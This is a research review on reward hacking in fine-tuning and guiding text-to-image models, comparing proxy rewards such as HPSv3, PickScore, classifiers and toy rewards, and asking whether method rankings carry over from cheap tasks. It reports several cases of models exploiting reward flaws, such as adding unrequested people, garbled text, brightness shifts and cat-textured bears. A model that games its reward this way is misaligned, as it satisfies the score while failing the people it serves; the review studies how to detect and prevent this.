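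Even a reward that wasn't used in training can miss serious damage. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), 30 training steps raised ImageReward from 0.84 to 1.12 on one set of prompts, while a measure of how much the images for a prompt differ from one another fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores one image at a time, so it can't detect this loss of variety, which a user choosing among four pictures would notice.

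Penalizing divergence from the original model is a common remedy, and *GARDO* reports better quality and diversity with its own version. Gao and colleagues, however, found that a plain KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably improving the true reward, so it worked much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

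### Better reward models and their limits

Researchers can also improve the proxy. Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on four preference models and reported that their own, HPSv3, gave more natural colors, fewer distortions and less reward hacking. But the later *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that tuning a model's sampling settings on HPSv3 usually raised its win rate according to HPSv3 but lowered it according to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. HPSv3 also scored a color picture above a black-and-white one that matched the prompt.

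In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) prompted a model for just a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 training steps on HPSv3, the model added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. They replaced the single score with a weighted list of written criteria, which an algorithm selects using as few as 256 human comparisons. A model trained on this list kept the hat and the snowball in their places.

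The choice of reward model can affect results substantially even when the optimizer stays the same. Ma and colleagues trained two copies of the image model Qwen-Image with identical settings, one on HPSv3 and the other on its successor, HPSv3++. Twelve people compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5 percent of the time. A benchmark that compares optimizers on brightness cannot detect a difference like this.

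### Five million votes and a veto

Arena runs a public leaderboard on which people compare images from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes. They used it to fine-tune two strong image models, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, and had Gemini compare the fine-tuned models with the originals.

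Even with so many votes, the preference reward did not clearly improve either model. At its best checkpoint, FLUX.2 beat the original in 50.7 percent of comparisons, effectively a tie. Ideogram 4 won only 26.6 percent, although its training also included a reward for rendering text correctly. During the FLUX.2 run, the reward kept rising while the images left out more and more of the requested content. Ban and colleagues explain that a single score lets gains in beauty make up for missing objects.

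They therefore added two rewards based on yes-or-no questions. The first checks whether everything in the prompt appears in the image. The second checks whether the image contains things it shouldn't, and applies only when the prompt seems to call for strict adherence, since someone who types "cat in red moccasins" may welcome extra scenery. With these rewards, the win rates rose to 64.2 percent for FLUX.2 and 55.3 percent for Ideogram 4.

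An examination of 205 remaining failures of the FLUX.2 model revealed two recurring exploits. The model wrote garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it drifted toward photorealism even when the user wanted a storybook illustration. Ban and colleagues built detectors for both and used them as a veto on the preference reward:

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the image's preference score relative to the average, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. An image with garbled text and a score of 1.5 therefore gets 0, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps that score. Images get no extra reward for passing the check, so the detectors do not become a new target to exploit. When Ban and colleagues added a reward for passing, the win rate was 52.6 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for the veto.

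The veto did not improve the overall win rate, which was 64.2 percent without it, but the versions with and without the veto lost on largely different prompts. Averaging their weights produced a model that won 66.0 percent. On the live leaderboard, where people vote, this merged model scored 1,202 points and the original 1,133, a lead that corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. The version without the veto had already reached 1,190, so most of the improvement came from the question-based training, and the last 12 points are within the margin of error. Ban and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

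They also varied the amount of preference data. The win rate was 53.7 percent when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7 percent with 100,000, and 64.2 percent with the full set. Aouad and colleagues predict this kind of slow growth, although their measure of reward is not the same as a win rate. All these runs used the same optimizer, so the differences come from the reward.

### Brightness as a warning sign

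Kao and colleagues observed that preference models often give too much weight to bright lighting, high contrast and sharp detail, so a method can raise the score by changing the light instead of making the picture that the user described. A method that is very good at raising brightness may also find this shortcut quickly, though none of these studies tested that.

The direction of the shortcut depends on the reward model. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid pictures, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, muted ones. Averaging the choices of several reward models worked best, probably because some of these biases cancel out. The over-saturated images that Hong and colleagues got from HPS are consistent with these biases, and so is the finding in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion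 Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) that training on PickScore reduced a measure of color variation to 55 percent of its original value.

Computed quantities are useful diagnostics because they take almost no compute to measure and do not share a preference model's mistakes. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks brightness, saturation, contrast, colorfulness and whiteness while a model trains on ImageReward. At each stage, the model generates 3,000 images from the same starting noise, so a change in the averages comes from the training rather than a different sample. If pictures of candlelit rooms became steadily brighter, a researcher would have reason to inspect them.

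Ban and colleagues randomly varied the same quantities (brightness, contrast and saturation) by up to 5 percent in their reward model's training images. They did this so that the model would rely less on small differences in these quantities and be harder to exploit.

A gain in reward can be real even when brightness or color shifts a lot. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* tested whether the color shift explained the gain by adjusting the original model's images to match the colors of the PickScore-trained model. The adjustment reproduced only 8 percent of the PickScore gain, so most of the gain came from something else. The trained model also scored higher on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward.

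Images of normal brightness can also come from a flawed reward. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that, of the facial features it examined, attractiveness correlated most strongly with high scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. The study found no such pattern for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, so the bias probably comes from training on human preferences. A model could exploit this bias by making every face more attractive, possibly without changing the average brightness of its images.

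## Classifier scores as stand-ins for human judgement

Image classifiers learn from photographs that people labelled, so a classifier's score for "toucan" reflects what people call a toucan. This places classifiers between brightness and preference models as stand-ins for human judgement. But the score is still computed from pixels, and a method can sometimes raise it without producing anything that a person would call a toucan.

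### What a class probability means

For each category k, a classifier's last layer computes a score z_k, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the network's categories, so the probabilities add up to one even for an image that shows none of them. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the labels that people chose. If the network is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the photographs with a toucan probability of 0.9 show toucans. This holds mainly for photographs like those in the training set, because the labels do not directly constrain the network's output for other images.

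Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, measured the uncertainty of one such network, Inception v3, which sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet categories. On ImageNet photographs outside its training set, its average uncertainty was 1.97 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 4 equally likely categories. On CIFAR-10, which contains very small photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was 4.66 bits, or about 25 categories, and "milk can" was among the ten categories it predicted most. On random noise it was 6.51 bits, or about 91 categories, though one might expect the network to spread its probability over all 1,000 when an image shows no object.

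Even a perfect classifier is a poor guide to what a typical member of a category looks like. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with numbers instead of images. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with variance 2, centered on −1 and 1. The best possible classifier then gives a number x the following probability of belonging to the upper class:

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

At x = 1, the center of the upper class, the classifier's probability that the number belongs to that class is only 0.73. At x = 10 it is 0.99995, although only about one in ten billion members of the class lie that far out. Both probabilities are correct, since a number near 10 would almost certainly come from the upper class if it occurred. But a method that maximizes this probability will move toward numbers that hardly ever occur.

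The steering objective from the first section suggests how far a method should go. Its solution multiplies each image's original probability by exp(r/β). If the reward r is the logarithm of the class probability and β is 1, the result is proportional to

p₀(x) · p(c | x)

With β = 1, the method multiplies the original model's probability for each image by the classifier's probability for category c. By Bayes' rule, the normalized result is the original model's own distribution of images in that category, provided the classifier is accurate. A classifier reward therefore has a natural stopping point, which a brightness reward lacks. With β = 0.1, the method multiplies by the tenth power of the class probability. An image of a toucan half hidden by leaves, with a class probability of 0.7, becomes about 35 times rarer relative to images of toucans that the classifier recognizes with near certainty.

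### Searching against DINO and CLIP

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested what happens when a search selects images by their class scores. Their model generates images of a requested ImageNet category. For each image, they tried up to 256 starting noises and kept the one whose result scored highest for that category. They ran the search once with DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images with only its final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, and once with CLIP, which compares the image with the category's name.

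They then scored 50,000 of the selected images with two standard measures, both based on Inception v3. The Inception Score is

IS = exp(average of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

where p(y | x) stands for the network's category probabilities for one image and p(y) for their average over all images. It ranges from 1 to 1,000. It is high when the network assigns each image clearly to one category and all categories appear equally often. It ignores variety within a category, so a generator that always produced the same perfect toucan, the same perfect bus and so on could score 1,000.

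FID, the Fréchet inception distance, uses the network's internal features instead of its categories. It compares their mean μ and covariance Σ in real images (r) and generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model's images have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, the FID is 0.09. If a search then brings the model's mean to 0.1 but halves its standard deviation, the average image is more realistic, but FID rises to 0.26 because the set has lost half its variety.

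The search against DINO and CLIP scores had much the same effect. With more candidates, the Inception Score kept improving, but FID worsened beyond a certain point. Ma and colleagues plot these results without giving the values. For a related search that moves through the noise in large steps, they put the turning point at about 1,000 network calls.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The selected noises may overfit the classifier, which worsens other measures, and they may cluster where the classifier gives high scores, which reduces variety. Ma and colleagues believe the loss of variety matters more for FID. Precision (roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose during the search while recall (the share of real images that the generated set covers) fell, which supports this view. Searches that made only small changes to the noise lost less variety. They suggest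 that a better solution would be to score the whole set of images instead of one at a time.

The rising Inception Score is weak evidence that the images improved, because the search selected for confident classification and the score rewards almost the same thing. Barratt and Sharma accept that the score tracks human judgement well in ordinary use, but they also made images that scored 900.15 without looking any more natural, while real ImageNet photographs score about 64. The score can also mislead when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) reports a score of 2.58 for a set of mostly broken faces and 3.29 for photographs of real faces.

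FID doesn't measure human approval either. Someone who wants one picture of a toucan might be happy with any of the selected images. Without human ratings, the experiment can't show whether people would have liked the individual images less.

Ma and colleagues also tried a score that ignores the category and uses DINO's or CLIP's features to measure how similar a nearly finished image is to the finished one. On ImageNet this score correlated strongly with the class scores, and searching with it also improved the results. The generator had already been given the right category, so the class scores may mostly have reflected how clearly formed an image was. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the strong correlation is poor discriminant evidence that the class scores measure category membership. The category-free score hardly helped for images generated from text.

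### Changing the score that guides the search

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, compared different scores for selecting images while keeping the search method fixed. They used Infinity-2B, an autoregressive image model that builds a picture in 13 stages, from coarse to fine, with each stage depending on the ones before. With each score, they selected one of 195 generated images per prompt. One score came from LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt, which makes it a kind of yes-or-no classifier.

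They evaluated the selected images on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that specify attributes, positions and numbers of objects:

| Score used for selection | Color | Texture | Spatial relations | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
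| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Selecting from 195 images by CLIP score did not improve spatial relations. The set must have included better layouts, because LLaVA-OneVision found them, but CLIP did not score them higher. LLaVA-OneVision is slower, however, taking 500 milliseconds per image compared with 25 for ImageReward.

For spatial relations, the choice of score mattered more than the search algorithm. With ImageReward, beam search reached 0.30 and simple selection reached 0.27, while simple selection with LLaVA-OneVision reached 0.35. For texture, all four combinations of score and algorithm ended between 0.74 and 0.76.

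These benchmark scores came from other networks, with BLIP scoring color and texture and an object detector scoring spatial relations and numbers. ImageReward is built on BLIP, which might explain its small lead over LLaVA-OneVision in color and texture. The results also depend on the image model. When Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward raised the score for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.32, a much larger gain than on Infinity-2B. The aesthetic predictor lowered texture scores on both models but slightly improved spatial relations on FLUX.1-dev.

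### Bears that a classifier accepts as cats

Selection can only choose among images that the generator would have made anyway, but fine-tuning and gradient guidance can change the images themselves. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by passing the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. They prompted it for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and trained it until ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, would label the result a cat. The reward was the logarithm of the cat probability.

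The animals acquired cat-like textures but mostly kept their original shapes. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies heavily on texture, as earlier research on such networks also found. They show sample pictures but do not report how often the method succeeded or what people would call the animals.

The experiment was designed to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs meant to mislead a classifier, so it does not show that ordinary fine-tuning ends this way. But someone who wanted pictures of cats could use the same reward and change only the prompt. The generator would then supply the shape of a cat, and the reward would still favor the texture. The pictures would look right, and nobody could tell from the score that it depended little on shape.

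Clark and colleagues see such failures as useful, since a method that finds a reward's gaps efficiently also helps people repair them. This is a good argument for using strong optimizers to test classifiers, provided somebody looks at the pictures.

A second classifier can catch some of the errors. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) steered a general ImageNet model toward two categories by following a classifier's gradient, then selected the best of several images. In one version, the same classifier did both jobs. In the other, a related network that works at higher resolution made the selection. A third classifier then checked the results:

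| Images to choose from | Correct category, one classifier | Correct category, two classifiers | FID, one classifier | FID, two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% | 188.5 | 178.4 |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% | 171.5 | 151.2 |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% | 155.7 | 127.8 |

Two classifiers choosing from four images did slightly better than one classifier choosing from eight. When the same network supplies the gradient and chooses the images, it apparently gives some images high scores because the gradient pushed them toward its errors. The experiment used only 256 images per category, which tends to inflate FID, so the values are comparable only with each other.

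The paper also explains that following the gradient alone leads to unrealistic images because gradient steps raise the classifier's score without keeping the image close to what the generator normally makes. Adding some noise back after each step and denoising again corrects this by pulling the image back toward the generator's usual output.

### Film reviews with a known reward

Language-model researchers use a classifier reward for a different purpose, which is to compare ways of training on preferences. In one task, a model continues the beginning of a film review from the website IMDb, and a sentiment classifier gives the probability that the text is positive. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used this task to compare its method, DPO, with the established alternative. DPO adjusts the language model directly on pairs of texts in which one is preferred. The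 alternative first trains a reward model on such pairs, then uses PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the language model to score higher on it. The classifier also supplied the preferences, by favoring the more positive of two continuations.

Because the classifier defines the true reward, researchers can plot exactly how much reward each method attains at a given divergence from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues note that the true reward is unknown in real applications. In their experiments on summaries and dialogue, they used GPT-4 to choose between responses, and they compared its choices with human choices only for the summaries.

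Because the reward was known, the researchers could also run a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model's. DPO still achieved more reward at the same divergence, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain why this version of PPO did worse. This would be very hard to establish with human raters, because nobody could give PPO their exact preferences as a formula.

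Later papers adopted the task. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) compared its method with DPO at 14 strengths of the divergence penalty. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a better trade-off between reward and divergence than DPO's. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used the task to compare new training objectives, and notes that the task, unlike the paper's other tests, doesn't need a language model as a judge. The token-level and discovery papers use the same publicly available classifier, so any peculiarity of that classifier affects both papers' results.

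The task leaves out the difficulties of working with people. The classifier's scores are consistent, whereas human raters often contradict themselves. The classifier also both labels the training pairs and scores the results, so its mistakes count as correct. A review that repeats "a wonderful film" six times might well score highly. Plotting divergence from the original model alongside reward gives some protection, because that model would rarely write such a text, but divergence does not measure whether a review makes sense. Someone who disliked the film would also want a negative review, which this reward would penalize.

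### Class membership as a narrow target

People disagree much less about whether a picture shows a toucan than about whether it is a good picture, as the agreement between raters in *NegT2IBench* and *CulturalFrames* suggests. This gives classifier rewards an advantage over preference models, because people largely agree on the target and can check whether a method has reached it.

Classifiers also do well by the causal standard of Borsboom and colleagues, because the presence of a toucan in an ordinary photograph affects the toucan score. But the bears with cat-like fur show that texture can affect scores too. A classifier may therefore measure category membership validly in ordinary photographs but fail on images that a method has optimized to raise its score.

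People need to check the optimized images. If they look at 300 randomly chosen results and find the requested animal in every one, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent. Testing the classifier on ordinary photographs would not support that conclusion. Using another classifier is cheaper than using people, but networks trained on the same labelled photographs are likely to share some mistakes.

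Some categories are hard to judge even though people rarely dispute what belongs in them. ImageNet has separate categories for many dog breeds, and most people could not say whether a picture shows a Japanese spaniel. The check would need experts for such categories.

With these checks, a classifier can support the claim that one method produces recognizable toucans more often than another. Someone illustrating a children's book needs a recognizable toucan, but also needs a particular style and the same bird on every page. If two methods both produce a recognizable toucan nearly every time, their classifier scores will be almost equal, even if one of them never produces a picture the illustrator could use.

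## Whether method rankings carry over from cheap tasks

A researcher who compares methods on file size usually wants to know how they would compare on something else. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for other tasks, models, measures and settings. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalizes. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, similarly define external validity as whether a causal relationship holds when these vary.

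When alignment methods are compared, the treatment is using method A instead of method B, and the measurement is the reward. Replacing a brightness reward with a preference model changes the measurement, and going from 45 prompts to 100,000 changes the population. A method that leads before these changes may keep its lead after one but not the other.

### Why an order can survive when scores do not

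Suppose that the score of method m on task k has three parts:

s(m, k) = a(m) + h(k) + i(m, k)

Here a(m) is the method's general ability, h(k) is how easy the task is for every method, and i(m, k), the interaction, is how well this method suits this task. The difference between two methods on the same task is

s(A, k) − s(B, k) = a(A) − a(B) + i(A, k) − i(B, k)

A task's overall difficulty doesn't affect the ranking of methods, because it changes every score by the same amount. If A scores 70 and B scores 65, and a new task is 20 points harder for both, A still leads, 50 to 45. B overtakes A only if the new task also helps B by more than 5 points relative to A. Rankings therefore carry over, even when scores change a lot, if differences in general ability are large compared with the interactions between method and task.

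For example, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results for several versions of a new ImageNet test set. On one version, which accepts the right label anywhere among a model's five best guesses, each of the 13 leading models scored 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points lower than on the original test, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. The top two models swapped places, but they had tied on the original test.

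A few tasks are sometimes enough to recover a ranking. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a few datasets to represent a large benchmark. For classifying time series, such as heartbeat recordings, the best strategy needed only five of 112 datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, careful selection did hardly better than choosing datasets at random. In both fields, the small set was a sample from the full benchmark. The result therefore does not cover brightness, which is not a sample of the things users want from pictures.

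### Random questions about hospital patients

The best evidence for cheap tasks comes from medicine, where researchers have long worried that only tasks written by clinicians can show which algorithms are better. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, tested this with 12 algorithms that predict events from patients' records, using two public collections of critical-care records, MIMIC-IV and NWICU. For each collection, they wrote ten clinically meaningful tasks, on matters such as organ failure and death, and generated ten others at random, which did not have to be clinically meaningful. In each random task, the algorithm predicts whether a particular code will appear in a patient's record within a set length of time.

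AI coding agents rebuilt all 12 algorithms, one agent per algorithm, following the same template and checks. Each algorithm therefore got about the same amount of attention, unlike in comparisons where researchers tune their own method hardest. Each algorithm's score was the probability that it rates a randomly chosen patient who has the event above one who does not.

Pollet and McDermott averaged each of twelve algorithms' scores over the ten tasks in a setting, then counted how many of the 66 pairs of algorithms kept their order in another setting. Depending on the settings compared, 50 to 61 pairs did (76 to 92 percent), compared with about 33 expected by chance. Between random and clinical tasks on MIMIC-IV, agreement was 91 percent. The same algorithm came first in all four settings and the same three came last, so most of the disagreement was over the order of the eight in between.

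Single tasks ranked algorithms less reliably than averages across tasks. A single random task reversed the overall order of a pair of algorithms in 8.3 percent of comparisons on MIMIC-IV and 10.9 percent on NWICU. A single clinical task did so in 15.2 and 16.7 percent, respectively. The interaction between task and algorithm accounted for roughly 24 percent of the variation in scores on clinical tasks and less than 10 percent on random ones.

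Chance may explain part of this difference. A random task needed at least 150 cases of the rarer outcome, while a clinical task needed only 40, so the clinical scores could be noisier. But six clinical questions appeared in both collections, and the algorithms' rankings were more alike when the question was the same. Noise would not produce that pattern, so some algorithms suit some clinical questions better.

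In one case, Pollet and McDermott could explain why the ranking of methods changed between tasks. They compared an algorithm trained to predict the next entry in a record with one trained to estimate the time until an event occurs. On NWICU, the second did better relative to the first on questions about the more distant future, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On MIMIC-IV, the correlation was 0.48, which could be due to chance. For image models, rewarding symmetry similarly favors methods that train the early denoising steps.

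They recommend random tasks for a quick first pass and clinical tasks for decisions about a particular use. This is sensible, and defenders of toy rewards could similarly propose comparing optimizers on brightness and file size, then testing the best few with people.

### What the medical tasks have in common

The random tasks were easy to create and had no practical use, but they were not proxies. Whether a code appears in a patient's record within nine days is a matter of fact, just as whether the patient dies is. In both kinds of task, an algorithm uses the same records to predict a recorded event and is scored on patients it has not seen. It cannot do well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, because the score depends on what happened to the patients.

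The error e(x) from the section on overoptimization is zero on both sides of the comparison, so the study tests whether a ranking carries over from one exactly measured objective to another. The closest equivalent for images is the agreement among brightness, compressibility and a classifier's score in Ramesh and Mardani's results. Moving from brightness to a preference model is a larger step, because a strong optimizer can find the preference model's errors.

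Random medical tasks are more like a new set of prompts for a reward that researchers already trust. They give good reason to think that such prompts can rank methods correctly without being realistic.

### A simulator with deliberate mistakes

A cheap task can also deliberately include the errors of human feedback. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which language models replace the people who compare two responses to an instruction. They trained each method twice, once on simulated preferences with simulated raters judging the result, and once on human preferences with people judging the result. The models are now old, but few studies have trained the same methods both ways.

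The score is the share of 805 instructions on which raters preferred the model's response to that of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. These are the results for the models that the researchers trained themselves and also tested with people, along with ChatGPT:

| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
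| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Expert iteration trains a model on its own best-of-n outputs, and binary FeedME trains it on the preferred response from each pair. Across 11 systems, the rank correlation between the human and simulated pipelines was 0.98. In the two mismatches, people preferred the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to the one fine-tuned on 52,000, and PPO to ChatGPT, while the simulated raters had the opposite preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider neither a serious mistake, since they would not expect more data to hurt or a small model to beat ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its responses short, and both kinds of rater liked long ones.

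In the second mismatch, ChatGPT led PPO by 14.6 points in the simulator but trailed it by 2.2 points with people. A rank correlation shows little about margins, so this reversal counts only as two adjacent methods swapping ranks.

The figure of 0.98 also includes systems such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA model. These are easy to tell apart, and the raters, but not the training, could affect their results. Without them, the figure falls to 0.94, based on the last six models in the table. Two of those six did not learn from preferences. The other four methods ranked in the same order in both pipelines, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

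Two other methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did so badly in the simulator that Dubois and colleagues did not test them with people. This saved money, but the comparison could not show whether the simulator had wrongly rejected either one. They note that several methods with good results on simpler tasks did not do well here. Quark's outputs, for example, scored increasingly high on the reward model during training, but the final model was no better than the one it started from.

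#### Feedback that was too consistent

The simulator's first version used a single GPT-4 prompt as the rater. This rater agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 percent). It matched people on this measure but was much more consistent than they are. A new answer from the rater differed from its own majority answer about 10 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people.

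This consistency led to the wrong conclusion about methods. As methods optimized harder, win rates rose and then fell with human feedback, the usual pattern of overoptimization, but they did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. With that prompt, best-of-1024 also appeared much better than PPO, although PPO was ahead with human feedback.

Dubois and colleagues therefore replaced the single prompt with 13 simulated raters that used different language models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the preferences at random during training. Overoptimization then appeared in the simulator too, probably because inconsistent feedback gives the reward model more errors for a strong optimizer to exploit.

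The improved simulator was better for comparing methods but worse for training a good model. PPO trained on its noisy preferences won 43 percent of human comparisons, no better than the 44 percent won by the model it started from. PPO trained on preferences from the single prompt won 50 percent.

For toy rewards, the failed first version is more instructive than the correlation of 0.98. The GPT-4 rater was a much better substitute for people than file size is, but it still misjudged the two best methods because its feedback had too little noise. A toy reward has none. Adding random noise to brightness would not fully solve this, because people's errors are partly systematic, such as their preference for long responses.

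Simulated raters remain common, and some newer benchmarks check them against people. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 language models by how well they improve a simulated user's mood and trust over a conversation. It repeats the ranking with a second simulator and compares it with people's choices between pairs of models. This checks how outputs are rated, but unlike AlpacaFarm, *EIBench* ranks finished models and does not retrain each method on human feedback.

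### Toy rewards against preference models

Two studies of image models each tested one set of methods on both toy rewards and rewards trained on human preferences. Neither reports how well the method rankings agree between the two kinds of reward, but their printed scores are enough to calculate this.

Wu and colleagues gave six fine-tuning methods, including their own, DRTune, the same computing time and learning rate, and measured the results on 400 prompts. HPS v2.1 and PickScore, the two preference models, rank the methods identically:

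| Method | Preference models | Compressibility | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRTune | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReFL-20 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ReFL-10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| DRaFT-LV | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DRaFT-10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AlignProp | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ranking the methods by compressibility gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the preference models, with 14 of the 15 pairs of methods in the same order. The aesthetic predictor was trained on human ratings, but its ranking has the same correlation with theirs. On this evidence, a researcher who had tested only compressibility would have put the methods in almost the same order as the preference models' scores.

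The ranking on symmetry carries over less well, with a correlation of 0.66 and 12 of 15 pairs of methods in the same order. All three reversals involve DRaFT-10, which is second on symmetry and fifth on the preference models. It trains the last ten denoising steps, so it gets closer to the steps that determine layout than DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last one. But each update takes longer, and within a fixed time it falls behind on HPS v2.1 and PickScore. AlignProp also trains earlier steps, about half of all steps on average, but it is so slow that it comes last on every reward.

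With only six methods, these correlations depend heavily on DRTune, which is always first, and AlignProp, which is always last. Among the other four, compressibility still correlates with the preference models at 0.8, but the correlation for symmetry falls to −0.2. That negative value is weak evidence, because none of the four came close to making symmetrical images, so their symmetry ranking only compares methods that failed at the task. The objective also included a CLIP term, so this was not a pure test of a toy reward.

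#### The same order with different margins

Takakura and colleagues compared steepest guidance, SVDD and DOIT with unguided sampling on two image models, using two toy rewards and three prompts: the golden-yellow lion, a rainy Tokyo street at night, and a watercolor of a mountain lake. All 12 combinations gave the same ranking, with steepest guidance first, followed by SVDD, DOIT and unguided sampling.

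The two preference models, ImageReward and PickScore, give another 12 rankings, and ten of them match. In the other two, both for PickScore on Stable Diffusion, SVDD leads steepest guidance by 0.05 and 0.03 points. Scores for individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so with 32 images per method these gaps are within the noise. The agreement is about as good as it could be, although any method that works at all will beat unguided sampling, so only the order of the other three methods was in doubt.

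The margins are another matter. The next table gives each rival's gain over unguided sampling as a share of steepest guidance's gain, with the lowest and highest values across prompts and rewards:

| Method and image model | Toy rewards | Preference models |
|---|---|---|
| SVDD, Stable Diffusion | 6–12% | 86–106% |
| DOIT, Stable Diffusion | 2–6% | 39–50% |
| SVDD, FLUX | 30–72% | 54–95% |
| DOIT, FLUX | 15–32% | 25–62% |

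Almost anyone who saw only the toy results on Stable Diffusion would give up on SVDD, but on the preference models it does nearly as well as steepest guidance and sometimes slightly better. The choice between them could reasonably depend on speed or convenience. The lion example fits this pattern.

Some of this may come from the settings, which Takakura and colleagues adjusted for each reward. On Stable Diffusion, they also used eight predicted images per step for the preference models and four for the toy rewards. For both toy rewards on that model, the strongest guidance they tried worked best on all three prompts, so even stronger guidance might have widened the gap further. For PickScore, the best strength was well inside the range they tried. This may be because very strong guidance damages the image, which lowers PickScore but not blueness.

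In the two studies, the methods ranked in nearly the same order on compressibility and blueness as on the preference models, but only roughly the same order on symmetry. This supports the premise that a method's lead persists when the reward changes. The studies don't show whether people would rank the methods the same way, because the preference models (HPS v2.1, PickScore and ImageReward) only predict human judgements.

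Wu and colleagues used DRTune to fine-tune a larger model, SDXL, on HPS v2.1, and had three participants judge the results for each of 400 prompts. The fine-tuned model won 69 percent of comparisons with the original and 37 percent with Midjourney, a commercial system. But the study did not include images from the rival methods, so it can't show whether people would rank the methods in the same order as HPS v2.1.

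### One set of models, two scores

In both comparisons, the researchers applied each method separately to each reward, so the rankings show which method best raises the reward used in training, whether blueness or PickScore. The results can be very different when researchers train models on one reward and score them with another.

Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, provide an example. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to raise the aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. They used DDPO, the algorithm of Black and colleagues, and their own method, PRDP, with three strengths β of the penalty for diverging from the original model. HPSv2 and PickScore played no part in training:

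| Model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

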